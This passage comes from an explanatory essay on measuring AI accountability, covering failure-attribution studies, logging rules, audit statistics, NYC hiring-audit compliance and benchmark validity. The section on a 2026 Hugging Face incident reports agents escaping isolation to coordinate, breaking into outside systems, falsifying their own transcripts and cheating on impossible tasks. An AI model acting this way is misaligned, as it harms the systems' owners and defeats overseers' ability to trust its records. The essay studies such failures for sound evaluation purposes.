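Kuesters and colleagues prove that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. For example, bidders in an auction may be able to check that the announced winner is wrong but not tell whether the auctioneer or another bidder cheated. When they applied their definitions to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, they found unexpected weaknesses, including one that made a protocol unusable in practice until they repaired it.

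Such proofs are possible because a protocol specifies what every party must do. An agent told to "find the cheapest flight" has no such specification, so it is often unclear whether a particular step broke a rule.

### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can read the records of a multi-agent system, in which several agents take turns on a shared task, and find the mistake that caused a failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems that had tried to answer questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark. An algorithm had designed 126 of the systems. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

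Three experts read the logs and labelled one responsible agent and one decisive step for each failure. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed and then checked one another's work.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then tried to reproduce the labels in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found an error, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log more likely to contain the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of system and over runs with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

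| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's headline accuracy figures are 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, but they come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than guessing when it had to name the step. On the algorithm-designed systems, when the methods were not given the correct answer, the step-by-step method scored 26.0% at naming the agent and guessing scored 29.1%, although Zhang and colleagues write that every method beat guessing at this task.

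For Magentic-One, the best of the three methods found the right step in 8.8% of the logs, or about five. Combining two methods raised this to 12.3%, at almost nine times the cost of reading each log once. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Accepting any answer within five steps of the label raised the best score to 43%, but some of these logs are only five steps long, so any answer for them would pass.

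Zhang and colleagues are more positive about using the methods to total failures by agent. For Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures. That could help an engineer decide what to improve first, but it fails the trivial-system check, because a program that always names the web-browsing agent would get the same result.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, did not consistently beat GPT-4o. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The problems with the labels would remain even if a newer model scored much higher.

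### Whether there is one true cause

The paper formally defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it and any later mistakes would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Taken literally, this definition always selects the first mistake in a solvable task, even a harmless one, because all later mistakes are corrected too. The experts were instead told to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake.

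Suppose three agents work out what a customer owes. Agent A misspells the customer's name in a note, which has no effect. Agent B reads the fee from the wrong table. Agent C, whose job is to check the fee, approves it. The formal rule selects A, and the experts' instruction probably selects B. Someone who thinks checkers exist to catch such errors would select C. If correct work by either B or C would have prevented the failure, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and choosing between them is a matter of convention.

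The experts' agreement shows that they could apply the same convention, but it doesn't show that each failure had a single cause. A benchmark could accept any label that at least one expert defended, or report the highest score a model can meaningfully reach given how much the experts disagreed.

The labels also conflict with the security definition. Under the guidelines, the experts had to pick an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake, and GPT-4o had the same instruction when it read the whole log at once. A judge that must always name an agent will blame one wrongly whenever the fault lies elsewhere, such as in a website that no longer has the information.

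The planted-answer check avoids some of these problems. A tester can corrupt one step of a successful run so that the run fails, then ask the model to find that step.

Rerunning a failed task would give more convincing evidence of the cause than reading about the failure. Suppose a tester restarts the run from step 4 ten times without changes, and it succeeds twice. The tester then corrects step 4 and restarts the run ten more times, and it succeeds nine times. This 70-percentage-point increase is strong evidence that step 4 mattered. A single successful rerun with the correction would be weak evidence, because one in five reruns succeeds without it.

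### What logs must contain

This kind of attribution depends on good records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to support monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

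The Act mostly leaves open which events to record, but it is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A summary titled *Article 12* lists what the logs of these systems include: the time of use, the database searched, the data that matched and the person who verified the result.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs don't capture. In the fee example, a log might record C's approval without recording whether C had been told to check the fee or only the arithmetic.

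Completeness is hard to score from the log alone, because a missing event leaves no trace there. A tester needs a second record of the same activity:

completeness = (sampled events found in the log) / (events sampled from an independent record)

If a bank samples 200 card blocks from its payment network and finds 190 of them in the detector's log, completeness is 95%. The score weights every event equally, so a log can reach 99.9% and still lack the one entry that explains a failure. Sampling events from around the time of known failures would be more informative.

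Replayability could be measured as the share of logged steps from which a tester can restart the system under the recorded conditions. The tester needs the exact model version, its instructions and the results its tools returned. Requiring the restarted system to repeat its original action would be a poor criterion, because agents' actions vary from run to run and a detector that always gives the same output would pass every time.

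### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about which conclusions those records could support.

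The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The board served as an independent record for checking the transcripts. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to an agent but not an action, and could not trace the last one. It concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90%, because many had gaps or ended early. The sample leaves some doubt about the higher figure, because even if the true share were exactly 95%, at least 99 of 100 messages would be traceable to these agents about 4% of the time.

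These results look far better than GPT-4o's. METR used a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the search, but finding the author of a message is also easier than finding the cause of a failure, because there is one right answer and a matching record can confirm it.

The selection of records greatly affected what the investigators found. On its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR learned only on the third visit, with the larger collection, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

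METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications were small, obvious experiments, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. A completeness score would not detect falsification, because a false entry still counts as an entry. Logs used for attribution therefore have to be kept where the agents they describe cannot tamper with them.

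The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Investigators need these to establish which of two agents acted first. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When it hid known times and estimated them again, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was wrong by around nine hours. The test included more times from periods with many known times, so errors in other periods may be larger.

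These records let the investigators identify the agents that set up the board, found working credentials and first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The investigators could not restart a run with one step changed to see what would have happened, because OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The analysis also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself under investigation as the model behind the other 5%. METR caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had presented a misleading picture.

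If the attack would have gone ahead without any one of its 700 attackers, most of them have a low degree of responsibility, whereas a condition they shared could have a degree of 1. Identifying the attackers therefore does not identify the main cause. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, and METR says this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover this, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that such work could take weeks or months.

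Assigning blame would require different evidence again. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. How much the company is to blame for what happened in July depends on when its staff learned of this and what they should have concluded from it. The company's emails and meeting notes are more likely to show this than the agents' transcripts are.

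## Audit results and incident rates

Auditors test a system to estimate how often a kind of failure happens, since finding the cause of one failure doesn't show this. Failures in use can be counted from incident records. To get a rate, either count must be divided by the number of tests or uses, and the number of uses is often missing.

### What a clean audit can establish

Suppose an auditor gives a bank's card-cancelling agent 300 requests and finds no violation, such as cancelling the wrong customer's card. If the agent's true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

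(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an audit finds no violations in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. After 300 clean runs, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 violations a day at a bank with 10,000 requests a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single violation raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one violation in 300 runs gives a bound of 1.6%.

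An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing the 300-run audit without a violation, and an agent with a rate of 1% has a 5% chance. Two agents with clean results can therefore have true violation rates that differ tenfold.

The bound assumes that the tests are drawn from real use and that the system behaves the same way under audit as in use. The system may behave differently under audit, and the bound then holds only for its behaviour during audits.

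Audit results often fail to predict incident rates because auditors write their own test cases. If 2% of real requests involve joint accounts and the agent always gets them wrong, an audit that omits joint accounts can find no violations, however long it runs. A random sample of 300 real requests would almost certainly include at least one. Auditors who search for failures can instead overestimate the incident rate. If 20 of their 200 specially designed requests cause violations, they have shown that violations are possible, but the rate in use may be far from 10%.

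The runs must also be independent. If the auditor repeats 60 requests five times each, and the agent acts the same way on every repeat of a request, the audit contains only 60 separate tests and the bound is about 5%. Missed violations also weaken the bound. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 600 clean runs for a bound of 1%.

An agent that refuses every request commits no violations, so the violation count fails the trivial-system check unless the auditor also reports how many requests the agent completed.

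### Query access and internal access

In Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the distinction is between four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen queries | Test sets and searches for harmful inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Searches guided by that information |
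| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity | Stronger attacks, study of internal representations, further training |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | Review of how the developer built and tested the system |

Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 3/*n* bound is consistent with this, since it depends on the assumptions above. Internal access offers another kind of evidence. For example, an auditor who can only query a language model has to compare examples to find out whether it adapts its answers to a user's politics, while an auditor with internal access can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods using internal access are still imperfect.

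Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend query access as the necessary minimum. It gives direct evidence about the system under audit and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. This position is compatible with the view that query access is insufficient, because a necessary minimum need not be enough. Cen and Alur also hold that black-box results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the system behaves the same way during an audit as it does in use.

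According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors' access to the most advanced models depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds no sign that any leading company has given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. If one expert needs five minutes to judge each run, they can judge 1,920 runs in 20 eight-hour days. Even if none of those runs showed a violation, a violation rate of 0.16% would still be plausible.

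Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps an audit. They simulated audits by training small neural networks as auditors, varying the access, the amount of data and the size of the auditing network. The first two tasks used small classifiers, and the third used four large language models. AUROC again measures how well positive cases are separated from negative ones, and random guessing scores 0.5.

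| Audit task | Gain from more data | Gain from more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average outputs for two groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small auditing networks | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped for others | Little beyond about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detect a language model's lies | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the last hidden layer, and by at most 0.01 with each further one |

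An auditor mainly needs queries to measure a gap between groups, because the gap is in the outputs. With yes-or-no outputs and 50 queries per group, the standard error of the gap can be as large as ten percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes 5,000 queries per group, and internal access is a poor substitute for them. Detecting a swapped answer takes more than queries, because nothing in a bare "yes" identifies the input that produced it.

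In lie detection, more data can partly make up for less access to a model's hidden layers. With 3,000 examples and no access to hidden layers, the auditing networks reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 examples and access to one hidden layer. But even with full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds, and for some kinds more access lowered it.

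Internal records don't help with questions the auditor isn't allowed to ask. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

### Counting audits under Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how often it scores them above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.84. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum. A tool that advances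 everyone has a ratio of 1, so the ratio alone can't show that a tool is useful.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these audits as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published the notice that applicants are supposed to receive. Eleven had published both, so at most 11 of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city had done so.

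The compliance rate can't be calculated from the 18 audits, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Those audits would mean 5% compliance if all 391 employers used a covered tool, 6% if 300 did, and 90% if only 20 did. Wright and colleagues list seven explanations for a missing document, including that the employer uses no such tool, has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has put the audit where nobody can find it. They call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can confirm compliance but cannot establish a breach. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

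The published audits may not be typical. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Some of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it, since publication could help somebody sue.

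Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audit reports and by November 2024 had found 44, covering 116 audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, they show that missing demographic data could often push a tool's impact ratio below 0.8. In the example above, suppose 40 more applicants didn't state their sex and the tool advanced ten of them. If all 40 were women, the tool would have advanced 52 of 140 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.74.

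The New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Complaints were an even weaker guide. The department received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. If real complaints were lost at the same rate, people would have made about eight. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them also can't complain about it.

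The 32 companies were an unusual group because researchers had already identified them as having published audits. The comparison excluded employers that had not published any. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches, so its lack of evidence is partly a result of how it looks for non-compliance.

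### Incident rates need exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, such as miles, task-hours or tool calls. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate. Pan and colleagues did this for the Californian road tests mentioned in the first section, which produced 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) between December 2017 and November 2019. Their model is

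expected disengagements in month *t* = miles driven × e^(α + β*t*)

where each company has its own α and β. A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling. The last column of the table gives the monthly change with an approximate 95% interval calculated from their estimates.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
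| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo has the most disengagements and the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with roughly 98,000 for Zoox.

It is less clear whether Waymo improved. Its β is −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 under a Poisson model, which assumes that counts vary only as much as independent random events would. That puts the estimate 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual 5% threshold. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what the model assumes, perhaps because the routes or the fleet changed. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √2.03, to 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring Waymo than to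 report progress. The falls at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same correction.

Disengagements differ from crashes because they often depend on a human decision to take over. A cautious test driver can raise the count while preventing accidents, and dangerous driving that nobody interrupts isn't counted. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe. Because crashes are rare, estimating their rate also takes far more miles. If a company had no crashes in 98,000 miles, a rate of one every 33,000 miles would still be within the 3/*n* bound.

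### What incident databases can support

Databases of AI incidents collect news stories and reports of failures, usually without any record of how much people used the systems. Engineers can use them to prove that a kind of failure has happened, find similar cases and choose faults to plant in tests. Pan and colleagues accept their use for classifying causes but not for estimating rates. A rise in entries could mean that systems fail more often, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested.

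Even with exposure, the number of reports depends on how many failures a company detects and discloses. In this made-up case, a company improves both its agent and its monitoring:

| | Tasks | Failures | Share reported | Reports | Reports per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 2 million | 120 | 90% | 108 | 54 |

The true failure rate falls from 100 to 60 per million tasks, but the reported rate nearly triples. A rival that does no monitoring reports zero incidents and so appears to have no failures. Ranking companies by reported incidents therefore penalises those that look for failures and discourages the others from starting.

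A second source can help estimate the share of failures that a company reports. Suppose customers independently notice 50 failures in year 2, and 45 of them are among the company's 108 reports. The company has then reported about 90% of failures, which suggests a total of 120. If customers and the company miss the same silent failures, the true total is higher.

Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. California's law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. A count of legally reportable incidents would leave it out.

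### Disclosure delay

Disclosure delay is the time from an incident until the people affected, a regulator or the public hear of it. In a 2026 incident involving a portal for Medicare, a public health-insurance system, the reported date of access was 18 June, and the government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September.

As with recovery time, the result depends on the date from which it is measured. If the company had discovered the access on 1 September, it would have taken nine days to give notice, and if it had discovered it on 20 June, 82 days. The full 84 days matter to the people whose data were at risk, because they couldn't protect themselves before the notice. The time from discovery to notice is a better measure of the company's candour, while the time from access to discovery reflects its monitoring.

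Delays before incidents become known also make recent months look safer than they were. A government count of June incidents could not have included this incident until 10 September. If only 40% of past incidents became known within 84 days, eight known incidents from 84 days ago suggest a true total of about 20.

The average disclosure delay covers only the incidents a company discloses, so a company can keep it low by never searching its old records. Suppose a company has disclosed four incidents, each after 10 days. It then searches its logs, finds a fifth that is 300 days old and discloses it at once. Its average delay rises from 10 days to 68, although a regulator would want both the search and the prompt disclosure.

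## Whether the measures agree and what they measure

A company's reported incident rate can rise because it has improved its monitoring, and a robustness ranking can reverse because a tester has picked another budget. Such results support a sceptical argument with two premises:

1. A measure of a system's property does not change with the tester's choices.
2. Scores for robustness, resilience and accountability do change with those choices.

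The conclusion is that these scores do not measure any property of the system. If so, a bank comparing two detectors by their scores learns only about the people who tested them.

### How much the scores change

Changes in set-up affect absolute scores more often than they affect rankings. Every model did worse on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test, but their ranking barely changed. Some set-up choices matter little. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tried three families of prompts and found that they explained little of the variation in results.

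Testers can also unknowingly make other choices that affect the results a lot. Microsoft (2026) describes coding agents that skipped login checks and simplified error handling because their working folder's name contained "poc", short for "proof of concept". A tester who used such a folder might conclude that the agent leaves out login checks by default, though it might include them in a folder with a neutral name.

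Scores also vary by chance. A post on Hugging Face reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 combinations of agent settings and tasks five times each. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination.

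Chance variation gives little support to sceptics of these measures, because a scale whose readings vary at random still measures weight, and averaging several readings makes the result more precise. But testers have to repeat runs to know how large the variation is, since there is no way to calculate the noise floor from a single-run design, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out.

### Properties that depend on conditions

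A property can be real even if its measured value depends on the tester's choices. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, so a tester can change the result by changing altitude. The property being measured is the boiling point at a given pressure, and a measurement is misleading only if the tester leaves out the pressure.

Robustness also depends on the stated conditions. The toy 900-euro detector gives the same answer on nine of its ten payments when amounts change by up to 100 euros. This result becomes an artefact only when a supplier shortens it to "90% robust". Microsoft's agent left out login checks in the folder marked "poc", and it would be a mistake to report this without naming the folder.

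Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence of reliability is valid only while the operating conditions stay materially the same, so a change to a prompt, tool or workflow has to be documented and the affected parts retested.

To be useful, a score has to carry over to conditions the tester didn't try, and listing the test conditions can't establish that it does. Any score becomes true once someone lists enough conditions. For example, a detector's result on ten particular payments last Tuesday is true of those payments, but a bank can't do much with it.

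Reporting the conditions of a test doesn't show that its score measures the right thing. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score for stability even if every condition were reported, although it detects nothing.

### Two accounts of validity

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), the psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid if and only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. For example, a thermometer is valid because heat makes its liquid expand.

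On this account, the best evidence comes from systems or people known to differ in the attribute being measured. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) gave 55 people the same financial-modelling tasks as AI agents. The three group averages were 43.2, 66.0 and 88.3, and all 12 senior analysts beat the best agent's 53.4. The scores therefore seem to measure financial skill in people. They may measure something else in agents, which can fail for reasons that rarely affect an analyst, such as a badly formatted file.

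*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested its scoring method on models with known differences in behaviour. The model meant to be the best came first on all seven dimensions, but a crude measure of general quality would also have put it first on each. The 16 more specific predictions are better evidence, and 13 of them were correct. The test used only ten scenarios per model.

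The causal account is hard to apply to constructs that may not be single attributes. Image classifiers that rank first under one norm can rank near the bottom under another, which suggests there is no general robustness for a test to detect. Borsboom and colleagues could accept this and say only narrower tests are valid, such as a test of robustness to small ℓ2 changes. The account is harder to apply to accountability, because accountability is a relation between parties and people disagree about what it should include.

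Jacobs and Wallach start from such disagreement in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). According to Rismani and colleagues, the paper shows that with common fairness metrics, the construct is often confused with the procedure used to measure it. In Jacobs and Wallach's view, establishing validity takes several kinds of evidence, such as evidence that a metric covers all relevant parts of the construct, agrees with other measures of it, differs from measures of other things and predicts related outcomes. They also ask what happens when people use the metric.

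One objection is that such a list can always be extended, so two reviewers can read the same evidence and disagree about whether it is enough. Agreement between measures is also weak evidence when they share a flaw, as two weak attacks on a classifier do. Including the effects of using a measure mixes the question of whether it is accurate with the question of what its use leads to. For example, a count of reported incidents may discourage companies from looking for more, but that doesn't make the count wrong.

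A buyer would do mostly the same work under either account. Under the causal account, the buyer deliberately introduces a difference and checks that the score reflects it. With Jacobs and Wallach's list, the buyer considers what else could have produced the score.

### Separating the system from the set-up

To find out how much of a score belongs to the system, a tester can try several systems under several set-ups. Each score then splits into four parts:

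score = overall mean + system effect + set-up effect + interaction

The interaction is whatever remains after the other three, and it shows how far a system does especially well or badly under a particular set-up. Two made-up cases have the same overall mean of 70:

| Case | System | Set-up 1 | Set-up 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interaction | A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| | B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
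| System effect | A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| | B | 70 | 60 | 65 |

In the interaction case, the systems have equal averages, and so do the set-ups. The claim "A is better than B" is therefore an artefact of choosing set-up 1, although "A is better under set-up 1" is true. In the other case, being system A adds five points to a score, and using set-up 1 adds five points for both systems. The set-up changes every score but not the ranking, so the sceptic's observation is correct but the conclusion is false.

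For agents, researchers have studied the scaffold, also called the harness, more than any other part of the set-up. This is the software that gives a language model its tools, keeps track of its work and turns its replies into actions. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested agents on 420 office tasks, and the model Kimi K3 scored 76.0 with one harness and 69.4 with another. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness brought gains comparable to those from choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suited some models better than others.

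*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four scaffolds on τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 percentage points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. But each combination had only one run of 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and chance could easily account for one or two of them.

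### How much more testing would help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated these effects from 29,923 runs on nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted a model as a separate entry for each level of reasoning effort. Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark may depend on the questions and the examiner. It divides the variance of the scores into components and asks how much of it would persist if the tester drew new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind:

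reliability of a model ranking = *V*_M / (*V*_M + *V*_MT/*t* + *V*_MS/*s* + *V*_R/(*ts*))

*V*_M is the variance from lasting differences between models, *V*_MT is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, *V*_MS is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and *V*_R is the remaining variance, including chance. The tester uses *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. A result of 1 means the ranking would carry over perfectly, and 0 means it gives no information about the models. The formula leaves out the effect of a scaffold that helps all models equally, because that effect doesn't change their order.

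Suppose *V*_M and *V*_MS are both 1 and the other two are both 4. With one scaffold and 64 tasks, the reliability is 0.47. Adding more tasks can't raise it above 0.5, because the scaffold gives some models the same advantage on every task. Using four scaffolds and 16 tasks also takes 64 runs per model, but raises the reliability to 0.64.

Results on the real benchmarks are similar. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding any number of tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. When Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems, each a model with its own scaffold, the reliability was 0.935 to 0.994. Reliability is higher for systems because a good match between model and scaffold counts as part of a system's merit, whereas it counts as error in a ranking of models. A bank that buys a finished agent can therefore trust these leaderboards more than a bank that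 wants to build its own agent around the top model.

They also estimated how similarly the same models would rank on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results, and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where they browse websites. These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the other three had three. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

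Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters to a regulator who wants to set a pass mark.

### Why two studies seem to disagree about scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) at first seems to contradict these results. Gringras ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

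Those percentages describe average effects, which can be small when large individual effects cancel out. For example, the map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has separate copies of the model work on them and combines their replies. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The two changes average one point, but the gap between the models shifted by 35.6. The share explained by benchmarks also has little to do with how models compare, because a hard benchmark can lower all scores without changing their order.

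Gringras traced part of the map-reduce effect to the format of the questions. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, most copies of the model never received the answer options and replied as if the question were open-ended. In a separate experiment, changing the format of otherwise identical questions moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The scoring method changed with the format, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The gap therefore reflects the whole testing procedure, and testers can't treat it as a change in how safe the models are.

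The other two scaffolds changed the pooled scores by less than two points. The sceptic's premise about changing scores therefore holds for only some combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the only way to find out which is to test them.

### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of an attacker's goals, such as getting a chatbot to break its provider's rules, that a tester judges an attack to have achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and are valid measurements of it.

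Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison that reported success rates of 0.89 for a new attack method and 0.31 for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each goal and needed only one success, while the older method produced a single final answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. They liken the comparison to one between two-year survival under a new medical treatment and three-year survival under the old one. The new method may still be better, but the two rates don't show that it is.

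Even when the quantities match, the judge can produce a false difference. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

*m* = *h*α + *f*(1 − α)

where *h* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

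| System | *h* | *f* | Judge's accuracy | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A tester who knows *h* and *f* for each system can recover the true rate as (*m* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*). To estimate *h* and *f*, people have to check a sample of answers from every system. A single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough, as the table shows.

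More repetition would not have revealed the problem, because the judge makes the same kinds of error each time. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the general rule that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in how generously language-model judges mark accounted for more than 94% of the variance of average scores when one judge marked one answer per question. The bias cancels in a comparison if the judge is equally generous to all systems, but not if it favours one of them, as in the table.

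The test requests can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from another study and found that answering only one of them would clearly have broken the provider's policy. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

Their argument concerns rates, and they accept that testers can still use attacks to prove that a weakness exists.

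### Which measures add to accuracy

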